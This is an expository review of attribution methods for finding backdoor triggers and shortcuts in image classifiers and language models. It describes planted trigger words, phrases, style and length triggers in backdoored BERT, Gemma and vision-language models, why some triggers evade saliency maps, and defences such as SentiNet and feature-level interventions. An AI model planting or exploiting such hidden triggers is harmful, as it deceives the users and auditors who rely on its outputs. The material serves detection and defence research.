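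The 75 seconds depend on the number of pieces, the hardware and whether the program processes many copies at once. Jain and colleagues report about 0.04 seconds for a batch of 128 photographs on a ResNet-50. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 copies would take about a third of a second. An engineer with one suspicious photograph therefore has time to repeat occlusion with several window sizes, which gives her a better chance of hiding the whole trigger at once.

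## What changes in language models and with triggers that have no location?

Attribution works better on text, at least when the trigger is a word. A trigger word is often one of the few dozen or few hundred tokens (words and pieces of words) in a film review, while a trigger patch in a photograph covers hundreds or thousands of pixels. In several experiments, the right token ranked first almost every time. But a trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length or style, in which case there is no single correct token or pixel to highlight.

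### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted special tokens in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also in the text. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. On each dataset, they trained classifiers based on BERT, a transformer, and on an LSTM, an older design that processes a text token by token.

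They then checked that the networks used the shortcuts. On new texts whose label depended only on the shortcut, the networks were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Networks trained on the original data were right half the time, the same as chance.

The score for a map was its precision. For a shortcut of k tokens,

precision = (number of shortcut tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, so the gradient at a token is also a vector, and the user has to turn it into a single score. One option is the vector's length and another is the mean of its entries. For the gradient (3, −3), the length is 4.2 but the mean is 0, because the signs cancel. The choice mattered a great deal, as these averages over the three datasets show:

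| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Input gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, best reference input | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

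Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient worked best for BERT but did badly on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Precision on these was close to 0.5 on every dataset, as it would be if the method usually found one token of the pair and missed the other. In the Wikipedia comments, a user would have had to go an average of 13 or 26 tokens down the ranking to find both. Bastings and colleagues suspect that skip connections make BERT's gradients less noisy than the LSTM's.

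Gradient times input, by contrast, found the single-token shortcut every time in the LSTM, but its precision was only 0.35 for one of the two-token shortcuts in long reviews. Testing only the single-token shortcut would have made the method look perfect.

Two weaknesses known from images also appeared here. Integrated gradients' results for BERT depended on the reference input, while using ten times as many steps made little difference. LIME did better when it replaced hidden tokens with the placeholder for unknown words than with BERT's mask placeholder. The researchers point out that BERT had not seen the mask placeholder while learning the task, so the placeholder itself may have changed the output, as coverings can in images.

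In these tests the researchers knew the shortcut, put it in every test text and used its size to set k. Each result also comes from a single trained network. Still, a precision of 0.99 in reviews of about 200 tokens is far better than any result in the image tests. An engineer who saw the same odd token at the top of many maps would soon become suspicious.

### Trigger words in backdoored models

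Later experiments used backdoors, and the testers differed in how much they knew about them. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) knew everything about the backdoor because they had planted it. It responds to texts beginning with "cf". They applied integrated gradients to an example to check their procedure, and the scores concentrated on "cf".

The trigger can also be an ordinary word. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a film review in which "brilliant" had the highest attribution until the trigger "entirely" was added. Across four sets of reviews, the average attribution to the trigger was between 0.05 and 0.27 in backdoored BERT networks and at most 0.02 in clean ones. This difference is much clearer than the one for the hospital tag, which maps often marked even when the network ignored it. However, Lyu knew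 the triggers and averaged only over attention heads that already focused on them. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others.) The difference across the whole network may be smaller.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, tested a defence that knows neither the trigger nor the target class. It needs some clean texts and access to the network's gradients and attention weights. The score of token t is

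score(t) = (aₜ − ā) · gₜ / ḡ

where aₜ is the total attention that the token receives, gₜ is the length of its gradient vector, and ā and ḡ are the averages over the text. If the highest score is unusual compared with those in clean texts, the program garbles the suspicious token by changing a character or two, and runs the network again. This is an intervention as well as a defence, because the wrong label should disappear if the token caused it.

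On BERT, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. Das and colleagues compared it with ONION, a filter that deletes words if a separate language model rates the text as more natural without them. ONION uses no information about the suspect network, so it serves much the same purpose here as the edge detector does for images. With ONION, the attacks on BERT still succeeded 3 to 18 per cent of the time, so the attribution scores did help the defence.

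Attribution helped less on DeBERTa, a newer transformer. Between 2 and 49 per cent of attacks still succeeded, and ONION did better in about half of the combinations. In the worst case, 49 per cent of attacks succeeded with attribution, compared with 4 per cent with ONION.

The triggers in these tests were rare words or short phrases. In the phrases, most of the score usually fell on one word, and garbling that word was enough to disable the trigger. For the trigger "james bond", the top token was "bond", and garbling it cut the trigger's success rate from 83 to 2 per cent.

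*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that made a Qwen3-VL model refuse to answer when a question about a picture contained the word "image" or "images". Input attribution ranked this trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases.

The attribution explained the alarm raised by a separate anomaly detector, not the refusal itself. The detector compares the model's internal representations from one layer to the next and flags unusual sequences. It flagged all 500 questions with the trigger and 2.6 per cent of clean ones. Removing the top-ranked word cancelled the alarm in 491 cases. For a second model, BLIP, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like an "o". Attribution picked the word containing it in 94 per cent of 1,500 cases.

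This procedure suits a user who doesn't know what is wrong, because it requires only clean examples of the task, not the trigger or a list of wrong answers. But Briglia and colleagues tested only one trigger per model and warn that the detector might miss a backdoor with a weaker effect on each layer.

### A property of the whole input

Attribution maps suit word triggers because both concern individual tokens. Bastings and colleagues chose word shortcuts partly for this reason. They doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

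A rule about length shows the problem most clearly. Suppose that a network assigns the target class to every text of at least 90 tokens, whatever the words are. Let the output be 1 for the target class and 0 otherwise. The scores depend on how the method hides a token:

| Method | Score of each token, 90-token text | Score of each token, 100-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one token at a time | 1 | 0 |
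| Replace one token at a time with a placeholder | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values with deletion | 1/90 | 1/100 |
| Shapley values with placeholders | 0 | 0 |

When input length triggers the bug, every attribution map is flat because all tokens contribute equally to the length. Each score is correct by its own definition, so a more accurate method wouldn't help. A list of separate scores can't represent the rule that connects the tokens.

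Integrated gradients have the same problem if the reference input r has as many tokens as the text x. If length alone determines the output, r also activates the backdoor, so the scores must add up to f(x) − f(r) = 0.

Style triggers in images are similar. If elephant-skin texture anywhere in the photograph contributes to the label "ice cream", a correct map might be equally bright everywhere. Casper and colleagues left their four style triggers, which have no usable mask, out of the attribution test. A blurred background does have a boundary, but maps matched it poorly in the radiograph experiments.

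A topic trigger is an intermediate case. If a backdoor responds to texts about football, a map might highlight "goal", "referee" and "penalty". A reader could guess the topic herself, but the same words would also fit a backdoor for sport in general. A method that hides one word at a time may also give all of them low scores, because the remaining words still indicate the topic.

### Length as a trigger

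Wen and colleagues tried attribution on a real backdoor of this kind. Their network, a 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma-3, sorted news articles by topic but labeled any article above a threshold length "World". They applied integrated gradients to an article that crossed the threshold just after the word "proportions". The scores were higher around and after that point, and no single word dominated.

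The map therefore showed a pattern, and the researchers, who knew the threshold, could see how the two were related. Someone who didn't know the threshold would see a highlighted stretch of news text and probably suspect the wording. Wen and colleagues treat the map as a qualitative clue that can't establish a cause. They used controlled interventions to find out what the network was responding to.

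They began with texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers that tell a transformer where each token stands:

| Change to the position numbers | Share labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 to each | 24.2% |
| Add 80 to each | 24.2% |
| Double the spacing | 81.7% |
| Triple the spacing | 100.0% |

The 24.2 per cent is the normal share of world news. Tripling the spacing stretches even a 30-token text over almost 90 positions, so the result fits a backdoor that depends on the distance between tokens. Every row used the same words, so the wording did not cause the change.

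The next test added 50 dummy tokens that the network was set to ignore. The share labelled "World" stayed at 26.7 per cent, whereas a genuine text of 100 tokens always got that label, so the physical length of the input was not the cause either. A third test used a simple classifier to distinguish long texts from short ones based on the network's internal representations. The classifier was perfect at every layer of the backdoored network, but in a clean network the information had partly faded by the last layer, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.90.

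The researchers could design these interventions because they already suspected length. An engineer who did not might delete a highlighted sentence, see the wrong label disappear, and blame the sentence, when the deletion had only made the text too short to trigger the backdoor. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same length would expose the mistake, because the wrong label would remain. Wen and colleagues saw the effect of shortening when they tested ONION at its most aggressive setting. It removed about ten tokens on average from 100-token texts, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 to 90.5 per cent because some texts became too short.

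### Scores for internal features

When no token is the right one for an attribution method to point to, a feature inside the network might be. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents the activity of one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's representation. Researchers hope that many of these features stand for something recognisable, such as a word or a style.

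Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, score feature i by

φᵢ = zᵢ (dᵢ · u)

where zᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and u is the direction that raises the logit of the target class relative to that of the original class. They studied backdoors triggered by a rare word, a natural phrase or a style of sentence structure. For each backdoor, they compared a clean and a poisoned model, both with and without the trigger, and selected the features whose scores differed most between the clean model on a clean text and the poisoned model on a triggered one.

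In a Gemma-2 model that classifies news, many of the 60 selected features were active mainly when the poisoned model processed triggered text. When the poisoned training examples had false labels, there were 35 such features for the rare-word trigger and 29 for the style trigger. When the examples kept their true labels, there were 10 and 16. The style trigger therefore had about as many of these features as the word trigger, although a style has no location in the text.

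An intervention by Zeng and colleagues supported the ranking. When they held suspicious features at reference values, the backdoors' success rate fell to 10.8 per cent or less in most of the experiments with false labels and 15.4 per cent or less in most of those with true labels.

This analysis requires knowing the trigger and having a clean version of the model. The features are also of little use without triggered texts. One of them had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model processed the trigger, but at most 0.5 in the other three conditions. On ordinary texts it would get almost no attribution, so the user would have no reason to notice it.

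A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature controls the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied language models with a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. For the French trigger, they scored each feature by

A = h · ∂M/∂h

where h is the feature's activation and M is the total of the logits for some French tokens minus the total for some English ones. This is gradient times input, applied to an internal feature. It estimates how much M would fall if the feature were absent.

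They then switched features off to see whether triggered texts stayed in English, and boosted features in texts without the trigger to see whether the model changed language. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, three candidate features ranked among the top 20 on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of the prompts. Switching off all three did not suppress the French, which rose from 71 to 77 per cent. Boosting any one of them produced French at most 3 per cent of the time.

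Features in a middle layer behaved very differently. With one autoencoder, switching off the selected features cut the share of French from 82 to 3 per cent, and boosting one of them produced French in 89 per cent of texts without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the last-layer features reflect an output language that has already been determined. The high scores of these last-layer features are not necessarily wrong, since the features may well contribute to the next token's logits. But the intervention experiments measured a different outcome, the language of up to 64 new tokens.

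The ranking was also not very selective. Of 130 candidate features across all layers of two models, 105 reached the top 20 on at least half of the prompts. The autoencoders had a target of about one active feature per token. If training came close to that target, being active was nearly enough to put a feature in the top 20.

Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger and used it to choose the candidate features. To approximate an audit without that knowledge, they also trained autoencoders on data with the trigger removed, but they still used triggered texts to select features. One feature found this way switched 91 per cent of ordinary English prompts to French. They concluded that tracing the path from the trigger to the behaviour still required comparisons with triggered text. Without those comparisons, an auditor would have found a feature for writing French, which is not a sign of a backdoor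 in a model trained on both languages.

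## Do mathematical results rule out reliable attribution?

No theorem rules out finding a trigger with an attribution map, but several results show that certain conclusions don't follow from the scores, even when the scores are exact. Unlike saturation, these limits would remain even with a better integration path or more computing time. How much they matter for planted bugs depends on what the user wants to learn from the map.

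### Completeness, linearity and random guessing

The best-known result covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, the property that makes the scores of integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(r). (With several reference inputs, the average of their outputs takes the place of f(r).) The other, linearity, concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

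A method is linear if, for every such model, it scores feature j as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. If a method has both properties, the score must be φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(rⱼ). Integrated gradients and SHAP have both, and people often cite these properties as reasons to trust them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a preprint that later appeared in the journal PNAS, ask what a user can infer from such scores. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output responds to small changes in one feature. She may use any decision rule she likes, as long as it depends only on the scores. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of the answer "responds" among all models that do respond. Its specificity is the lowest probability of "doesn't respond" among all models that don't. The theorem is

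specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect rule would score 2, and a coin flip already scores 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as the output rising or falling.

The theorem applies when the reference input lies outside the range of values that the question is about and the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

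One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the input be x = 1 and the reference r = 0, and join the values in each row with straight lines:

| Model | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Score, f(1) − f(0) | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near the input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Rising near the input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| Falling near the input | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |
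| Flat everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

An engineer who sees a score of 1 can't tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or do nothing. A score of 0 can be just as misleading. If f(0) were 1 in the rising model, the score would be 0 even though the output responds strongly to the feature.

For any decision rule, let q be the probability that it answers "responds" when the score is 1. The flat model limits the rule's specificity to at most 1 − q, and the rising model limits its sensitivity to at most q, so their sum can't exceed 1. By linearity, the argument extends to many features, because the engineer's opponent can build the function for each feature separately.

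The score does exactly measure something else, the difference in output between x = 1 and x = 0, which is more useful to someone looking for a trigger. If the reference input were a clean copy of the photograph, only the trigger's pixels would differ from it, and integrated gradients would attribute the whole difference in output to them. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the comparison extends all the way to the reference. But engineers rarely have a clean copy, and a black or blurred reference changes the harvester as well as the square.

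### Are trained networks better behaved?

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the worst model of each kind, so a few contrived models could produce the result. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out some helpful structure in trained networks. They respond to this objection with a calculation and an experiment.

The calculation uses the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain reference values that average zero, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the functions. The failure is therefore not rare, at least in this family.

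The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, such as credit applications, and three were sets of small images (digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For 20 examples per network, they asked whether raising a single feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds unusually strongly to that feature. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network each time.

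Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which do not satisfy completeness, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

The image result is less of a problem for trigger detection than it sounds, because each question concerned a single pixel. When the researchers changed a feature by less than 1 per cent of its range, the output sometimes didn't change at all within the computer's precision. A patch of 4,096 pixels that decides the label has a much larger effect on the output.

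Methods with both properties can also work in trained networks, as integrated gradients did when Bastings and colleagues planted single words in texts for an LSTM. The theorem is consistent with this, but it means that the engineer needs some reason besides the scores, such as a test with planted words, to believe that the method works on her kind of network.

### Putting a defined question to the model

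Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether a network responds to a watermark, for example, a program can set the watermark's pixels to random nearby values and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. This test never reports an effect that isn't there. It can miss a real one, but each additional run makes that less likely, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change.

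For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive network more than 90 per cent of the time. A network counts as sensitive if its output changes by more than 1 per cent when the pixels change by 5 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is impractical for a large patch if each pixel varies separately.

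Testing whether the yellow square as a whole matters takes much less work. The engineer can replace the entire square with hay, or paste it onto a few clean photographs, and check whether the model's labels change.

Asking an attribution method about whole regions is less safe. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for groups of features as well, and a region's score can mislead even about its complete removal. Suppose the network answers "tench" for the stamped photograph and also, by some accident of training, for a blank grey picture. It doesn't answer "tench" for the square alone on grey, or for the photograph without the square. If the square is one feature and the rest of the photograph is the other, the square's Shapley value is

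½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = 0

although removing the square changes the label. The first bracket compares two grey pictures that the engineer doesn't care about, and it cancels the second, which she does.

Occlusion makes only the second kind of comparison and repeats it at every position. It is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This is consistent with occlusion ranking first in the test by Casper and colleagues, but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody has established mathematically when the more efficient perturbation methods are reliable.

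### Features that a model subtracts

A second line of argument concerns maps that highlight too much. The simplest example, which appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal the model should recover and d is an unrelated disturbance. For example, x₁ could be the brightness of an object, x₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, and d the lighting. The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. The wall's brightness is unrelated to the label, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as the object's.

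If s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, −1). With zero as the reference, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (4, −3). Most of the magnitude of these attributions comes from the lighting, d.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that its weight has no upper limit relative to the useful feature's. In their example, only the first feature carries the label, but the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear classifier then has

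w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.9 and ten times as much noise in the first feature, the irrelevant feature's weight is nine times the relevant one's.

Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. The input gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP and LRP all violate this requirement. Tests that delete the highest-scoring features don't expose the problem, because deleting a suppressor (a feature that the model uses but that has no association with the label) makes the model less accurate.

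Whether the scores are wrong depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has that statistical relation. An engineer who is debugging often wants to know about influence instead. The model does use the wall, and painting over it would change the model's output. But the score doesn't show that the model uses the wall to cancel the lighting.

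This makes a highlighted feature ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from other features. The hospital tag on a radiograph could be ambiguous in the same way. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that attribution methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a feature associated with the label through some other cause.

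Suppression can't explain why a saliency map misses a trigger. Data poisoning gives the trigger a strong association with the target class, which makes it the opposite of a suppressor. Suppression could only make other parts of the photograph so bright on the map that the trigger stands out less.

It is a more plausible explanation for false alarms, such as the useless watermark in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, because a network could learn to subtract a translucent watermark from the picture underneath. But the watermark's scores were highest in networks trained without any watermarks, which had no opportunity to learn this correction, so something else must have caused most of the effect.

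One remedy, the Pattern approach, scores a feature by how it varies with the model's output across a dataset. In the lighting example, the wall scores zero because the lighting is unrelated to s. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions extend the idea to non-linear models. The approach may miss a backdoor's trigger if the dataset contains few or no stamped photographs, because the trigger's pixels will then show little association with "tench".

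### Features that always occur together

The third result concerns rankings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful: it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's own scores do.
- It is stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete: it decides every pair, without ties.

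"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores that add up. (The paper also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since integrated gradients has both.)

The proof takes a few lines and has been checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If two features, j and k, carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on j, and another run a model that relies more on k. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, and if the ranking is also stable, it has to keep that order for both models. It is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

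Caraker and colleagues demonstrate this on a table of breast-cancer measurements, ranking features by their average absolute SHAP value. Two measurements of cell size, a perimeter and an area, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models made of decision trees, the order of these two features differed in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. For neural networks, the figure was 40 per cent.

Neural networks were less stable overall than the trees. For the networks, 87 per cent of all feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 37 per cent for the trees. Random sampling inside SHAP explains little of this instability. When the researchers kept one network fixed and repeated only the sampling, 11 per cent of pairs were unstable.

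Correlation alone doesn't cause the problem. Another pair in the same table had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed only 2 per cent of the time.

The researchers suggest either averaging scores over many retrained models and reporting ties, or reporting one total for each group of correlated features. Averaging can take a lot of computation. The order of perimeter and area still changed 30 per cent of the time with averages over 25 models. It never changed with averages over 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there may have been only one possible average.

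The following argument about trigger patches is an inference, not a finding of the paper. The yellow square always appears whole in the poisoned photographs, so nothing in the labels favors its upper half over its lower half as a cue. One network may learn to rely on the upper half and a retrained one on the lower half. Then no fixed ranking of the two halves would be right for both networks, and a trigger mask that weights all pixels equally would be wrong for both.

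The inference has limits. Some parts of a patch may be easier to learn than others, such as a sharp corner compared with a plain middle, and most networks would then rank those parts the same way. More importantly, the conflict is between parts of the square. The hay doesn't predict "tench", so it isn't interchangeable with the square, and the square's total score could be stable even if its pixels' scores are not. An engineer examining one trained network also doesn't need a ranking that stays the same after retraining. The result is therefore a reason to doubt pixel-exact masks, but it doesn't explain why a map would miss the whole patch.

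It matters more for detecting a bug by comparing maps. Ordinary photographs contain many features that occur together, such as the wheels and windows of a car, and two normal networks may rely on them to different degrees. This could be one reason Ye and Farnia found so little similarity between the maps of two such networks.

### Choices left unstated

Sarpong and Commey offer a less pessimistic account. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that many reported failures come from assumptions that nobody stated. Their taxonomy reduces the methods to five choices:

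| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent |
| Reference | What the input is compared with |
| Path | Which intermediate inputs contribute gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | How a backward pass divides the output among neurons |

On this view, a map that changes with the reference input is working correctly, because each reference defines a different question. The change is a fault only if the researcher hides the reference or presents the result as the only possible one. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published studies that covers the reference, along with the output explained, the size of the features, any processing of the map and the random seeds.

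These results also suggest an order of checks for when two methods disagree. The first is whether both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The second is whether they use the same reference and treat absent features the same way, and the third is how large the sampling error is. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

Few of the conflicts between trigger tests would amount to real disagreements about a method. For example, tests of occlusion gave opposite results, but they used different settings and scoring rules, so the results don't yet show a contradiction about occlusion itself.

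However, reporting a choice doesn't remove its effects. Integrated gradients with a black reference will give a black sticker a score of zero, even if the researcher reports the reference in full. The report helps a reader predict this blind spot, but an engineer who doesn't know the trigger's colour can't choose the right reference in advance and can only try several.

### How well the results match the trigger tests

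The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is consistent with the failures in the 16-method test, but it doesn't predict which methods failed. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP have both properties the theorem assumes, and on average they did no better than the edge detector. But Shapley value sampling, which approximates scores with the same two properties, did better. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they also failed.

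None of the results implies that a saliency map should show low attribution at a patch that produces the wrong label more than 90 per cent of the time. Such failures need a more specific cause, which researchers have to establish by experiment. Possible causes include positive and negative contributions that cancel, a coarse grid, or a backward pass that doesn't depend on the upper layers.

The results also don't explain the flat maps produced when an input's length triggers the bug. The scores in those maps can be complete, linear and identical in every retrained network, with every assumption stated, and a reader still couldn't tell from them that length is the trigger.

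## When have attribution maps exposed real bugs?

Attribution maps have helped researchers find several bugs that nobody planted. In the best-documented cases, researchers suspected a bug after seeing a map, then confirmed it by editing the images and rerunning the model.

### A tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. They were a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns and passes the summary to a linear model. Their accuracy on horses did not look suspicious. Average precision was 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

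The researchers made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In one horse photograph, the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map marked the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and people had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

The map had led the researchers to a real bug, though it was in the Fisher vector classifier rather than a neural network. When they edited the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car "horse".

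### Padding around aeroplanes

The neural network had a bug too, but the researchers missed it when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a class into groups. The program shrinks every map to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let W be a table with wᵢⱼ = 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and let D be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The program then computes the eigenvalues of

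L = D − W

or, in practice, of a rescaled version. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if two maps of a tag link only to each other, and two maps of a horse do the same, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

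For the Fisher vector classifier, this gave four groups of horse maps. One marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles, and two marked the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. For the neural network, one group of aeroplane maps was bright along the top and bottom edges. The software had made each photograph square by repeating its border pixels, which usually added plain blue strips to aeroplane photographs.

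To test the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips with mirrored content, a single colour or random noise, or cropped the photograph instead. The "aeroplane" score fell in each case, and noise lowered it most. Other causes may explain part of the fall, since cropping enlarges the aeroplane and noise is unlike the training images. The network seems to have relied mainly on the aeroplanes, so the strips were a weaker shortcut than the horse tag. A map could highlight this preprocessing fault because it was confined to two strips, whereas such faults often leave no particular region to highlight.

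### Marks outside the lungs

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had evidence of a problem before they made any maps. They trained networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive radiographs came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from one hospital in the United States, so any consistent difference between the two sources could reveal the label. The networks lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain.

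The researchers then used expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as references. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges, shoulders and laterality markers (letters that label the left or right side of the body).

To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image (a factor of about 280 in the odds) and rose by 13.85 for the negative one (a factor of about a million). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random patch matched the first change and only four exceeded the second. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative radiograph, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57.

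The drop in performance showed that the networks relied on something specific to the training data, and the maps suggested what it was. The maps also helped with a problem that testing on outside data can miss. The Spanish data had the same difference in patient position, so a network could use it there and still appear to generalise.

The researchers also found clues without the maps, by training a generative model to make negative radiographs look positive. The model often changed the markers and borders. All these results come from the researchers' own replicas, so they don't prove that every published detector used the same shortcuts.

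Attribution maps are much harder to interpret without an intervention. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that marked wires, tubes and annotations, but describes these only as possible shortcuts. That caution is sensible because Clark and colleagues found that maps highlighted watermarks even for networks that had never learned to use them.

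### Snow behind wolves

The well-known classifier that recognised wolves by snow was a deliberate demonstration. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from a neural network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier had mislabeled two of the images, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations from LIME, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow or the background, and 3 trusted the classifier. The study had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the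 improvement may not be due to LIME.

The same paper describes a less famous case in which the flaw was real. A classifier of online discussion posts was 94.0 per cent accurate on its usual test set but only 57.3 per cent accurate on a separate collection of texts about religion. The researchers knew about this gap and recruited members of the public who did not. These recruits deleted any of LIME's highest-ranked words that seemed irrelevant to the topic. The retrained classifiers did better on the separate collection, and they improved more when a program chose a varied set of posts to explain than when it chose posts at random.

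### Maps inside backdoor defences

Some defences against backdoors use maps automatically, while the network is in operation. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, try to detect photographs that contain a trigger:

1. Grad-CAM marks the regions that support the predicted label. The program also makes versions that leave out regions supporting other likely labels.
2. The program pastes each region onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many get the same label as the suspicious one.
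3. It fills the region with noise, pastes it again and records the network's confidence. Low confidence suggests that the region changes labels just by covering up the object.
4. It flags the photograph if this combination of results is unusual compared with those for clean photographs.

For the harvester with a yellow square, pasting the square onto clean photographs would make the network classify most of them as "tench", while pasting a wheel would not.

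On a face-recognition network, the defence flagged 365 of the 368 photographs whose trigger had fooled the network (99.2 per cent) and less than 1 per cent of clean photographs. It did worse on a road-sign detector with a yellow flower as the trigger, flagging 114 of 134 triggered signs (85 per cent) and 19 of 145 clean ones (13 per cent). Chou and colleagues suspect that the road-sign detector's coarser Grad-CAM maps caused the worse results. Their overall detection rate of 96.22 per cent also includes stickers that fool networks without a backdoor.

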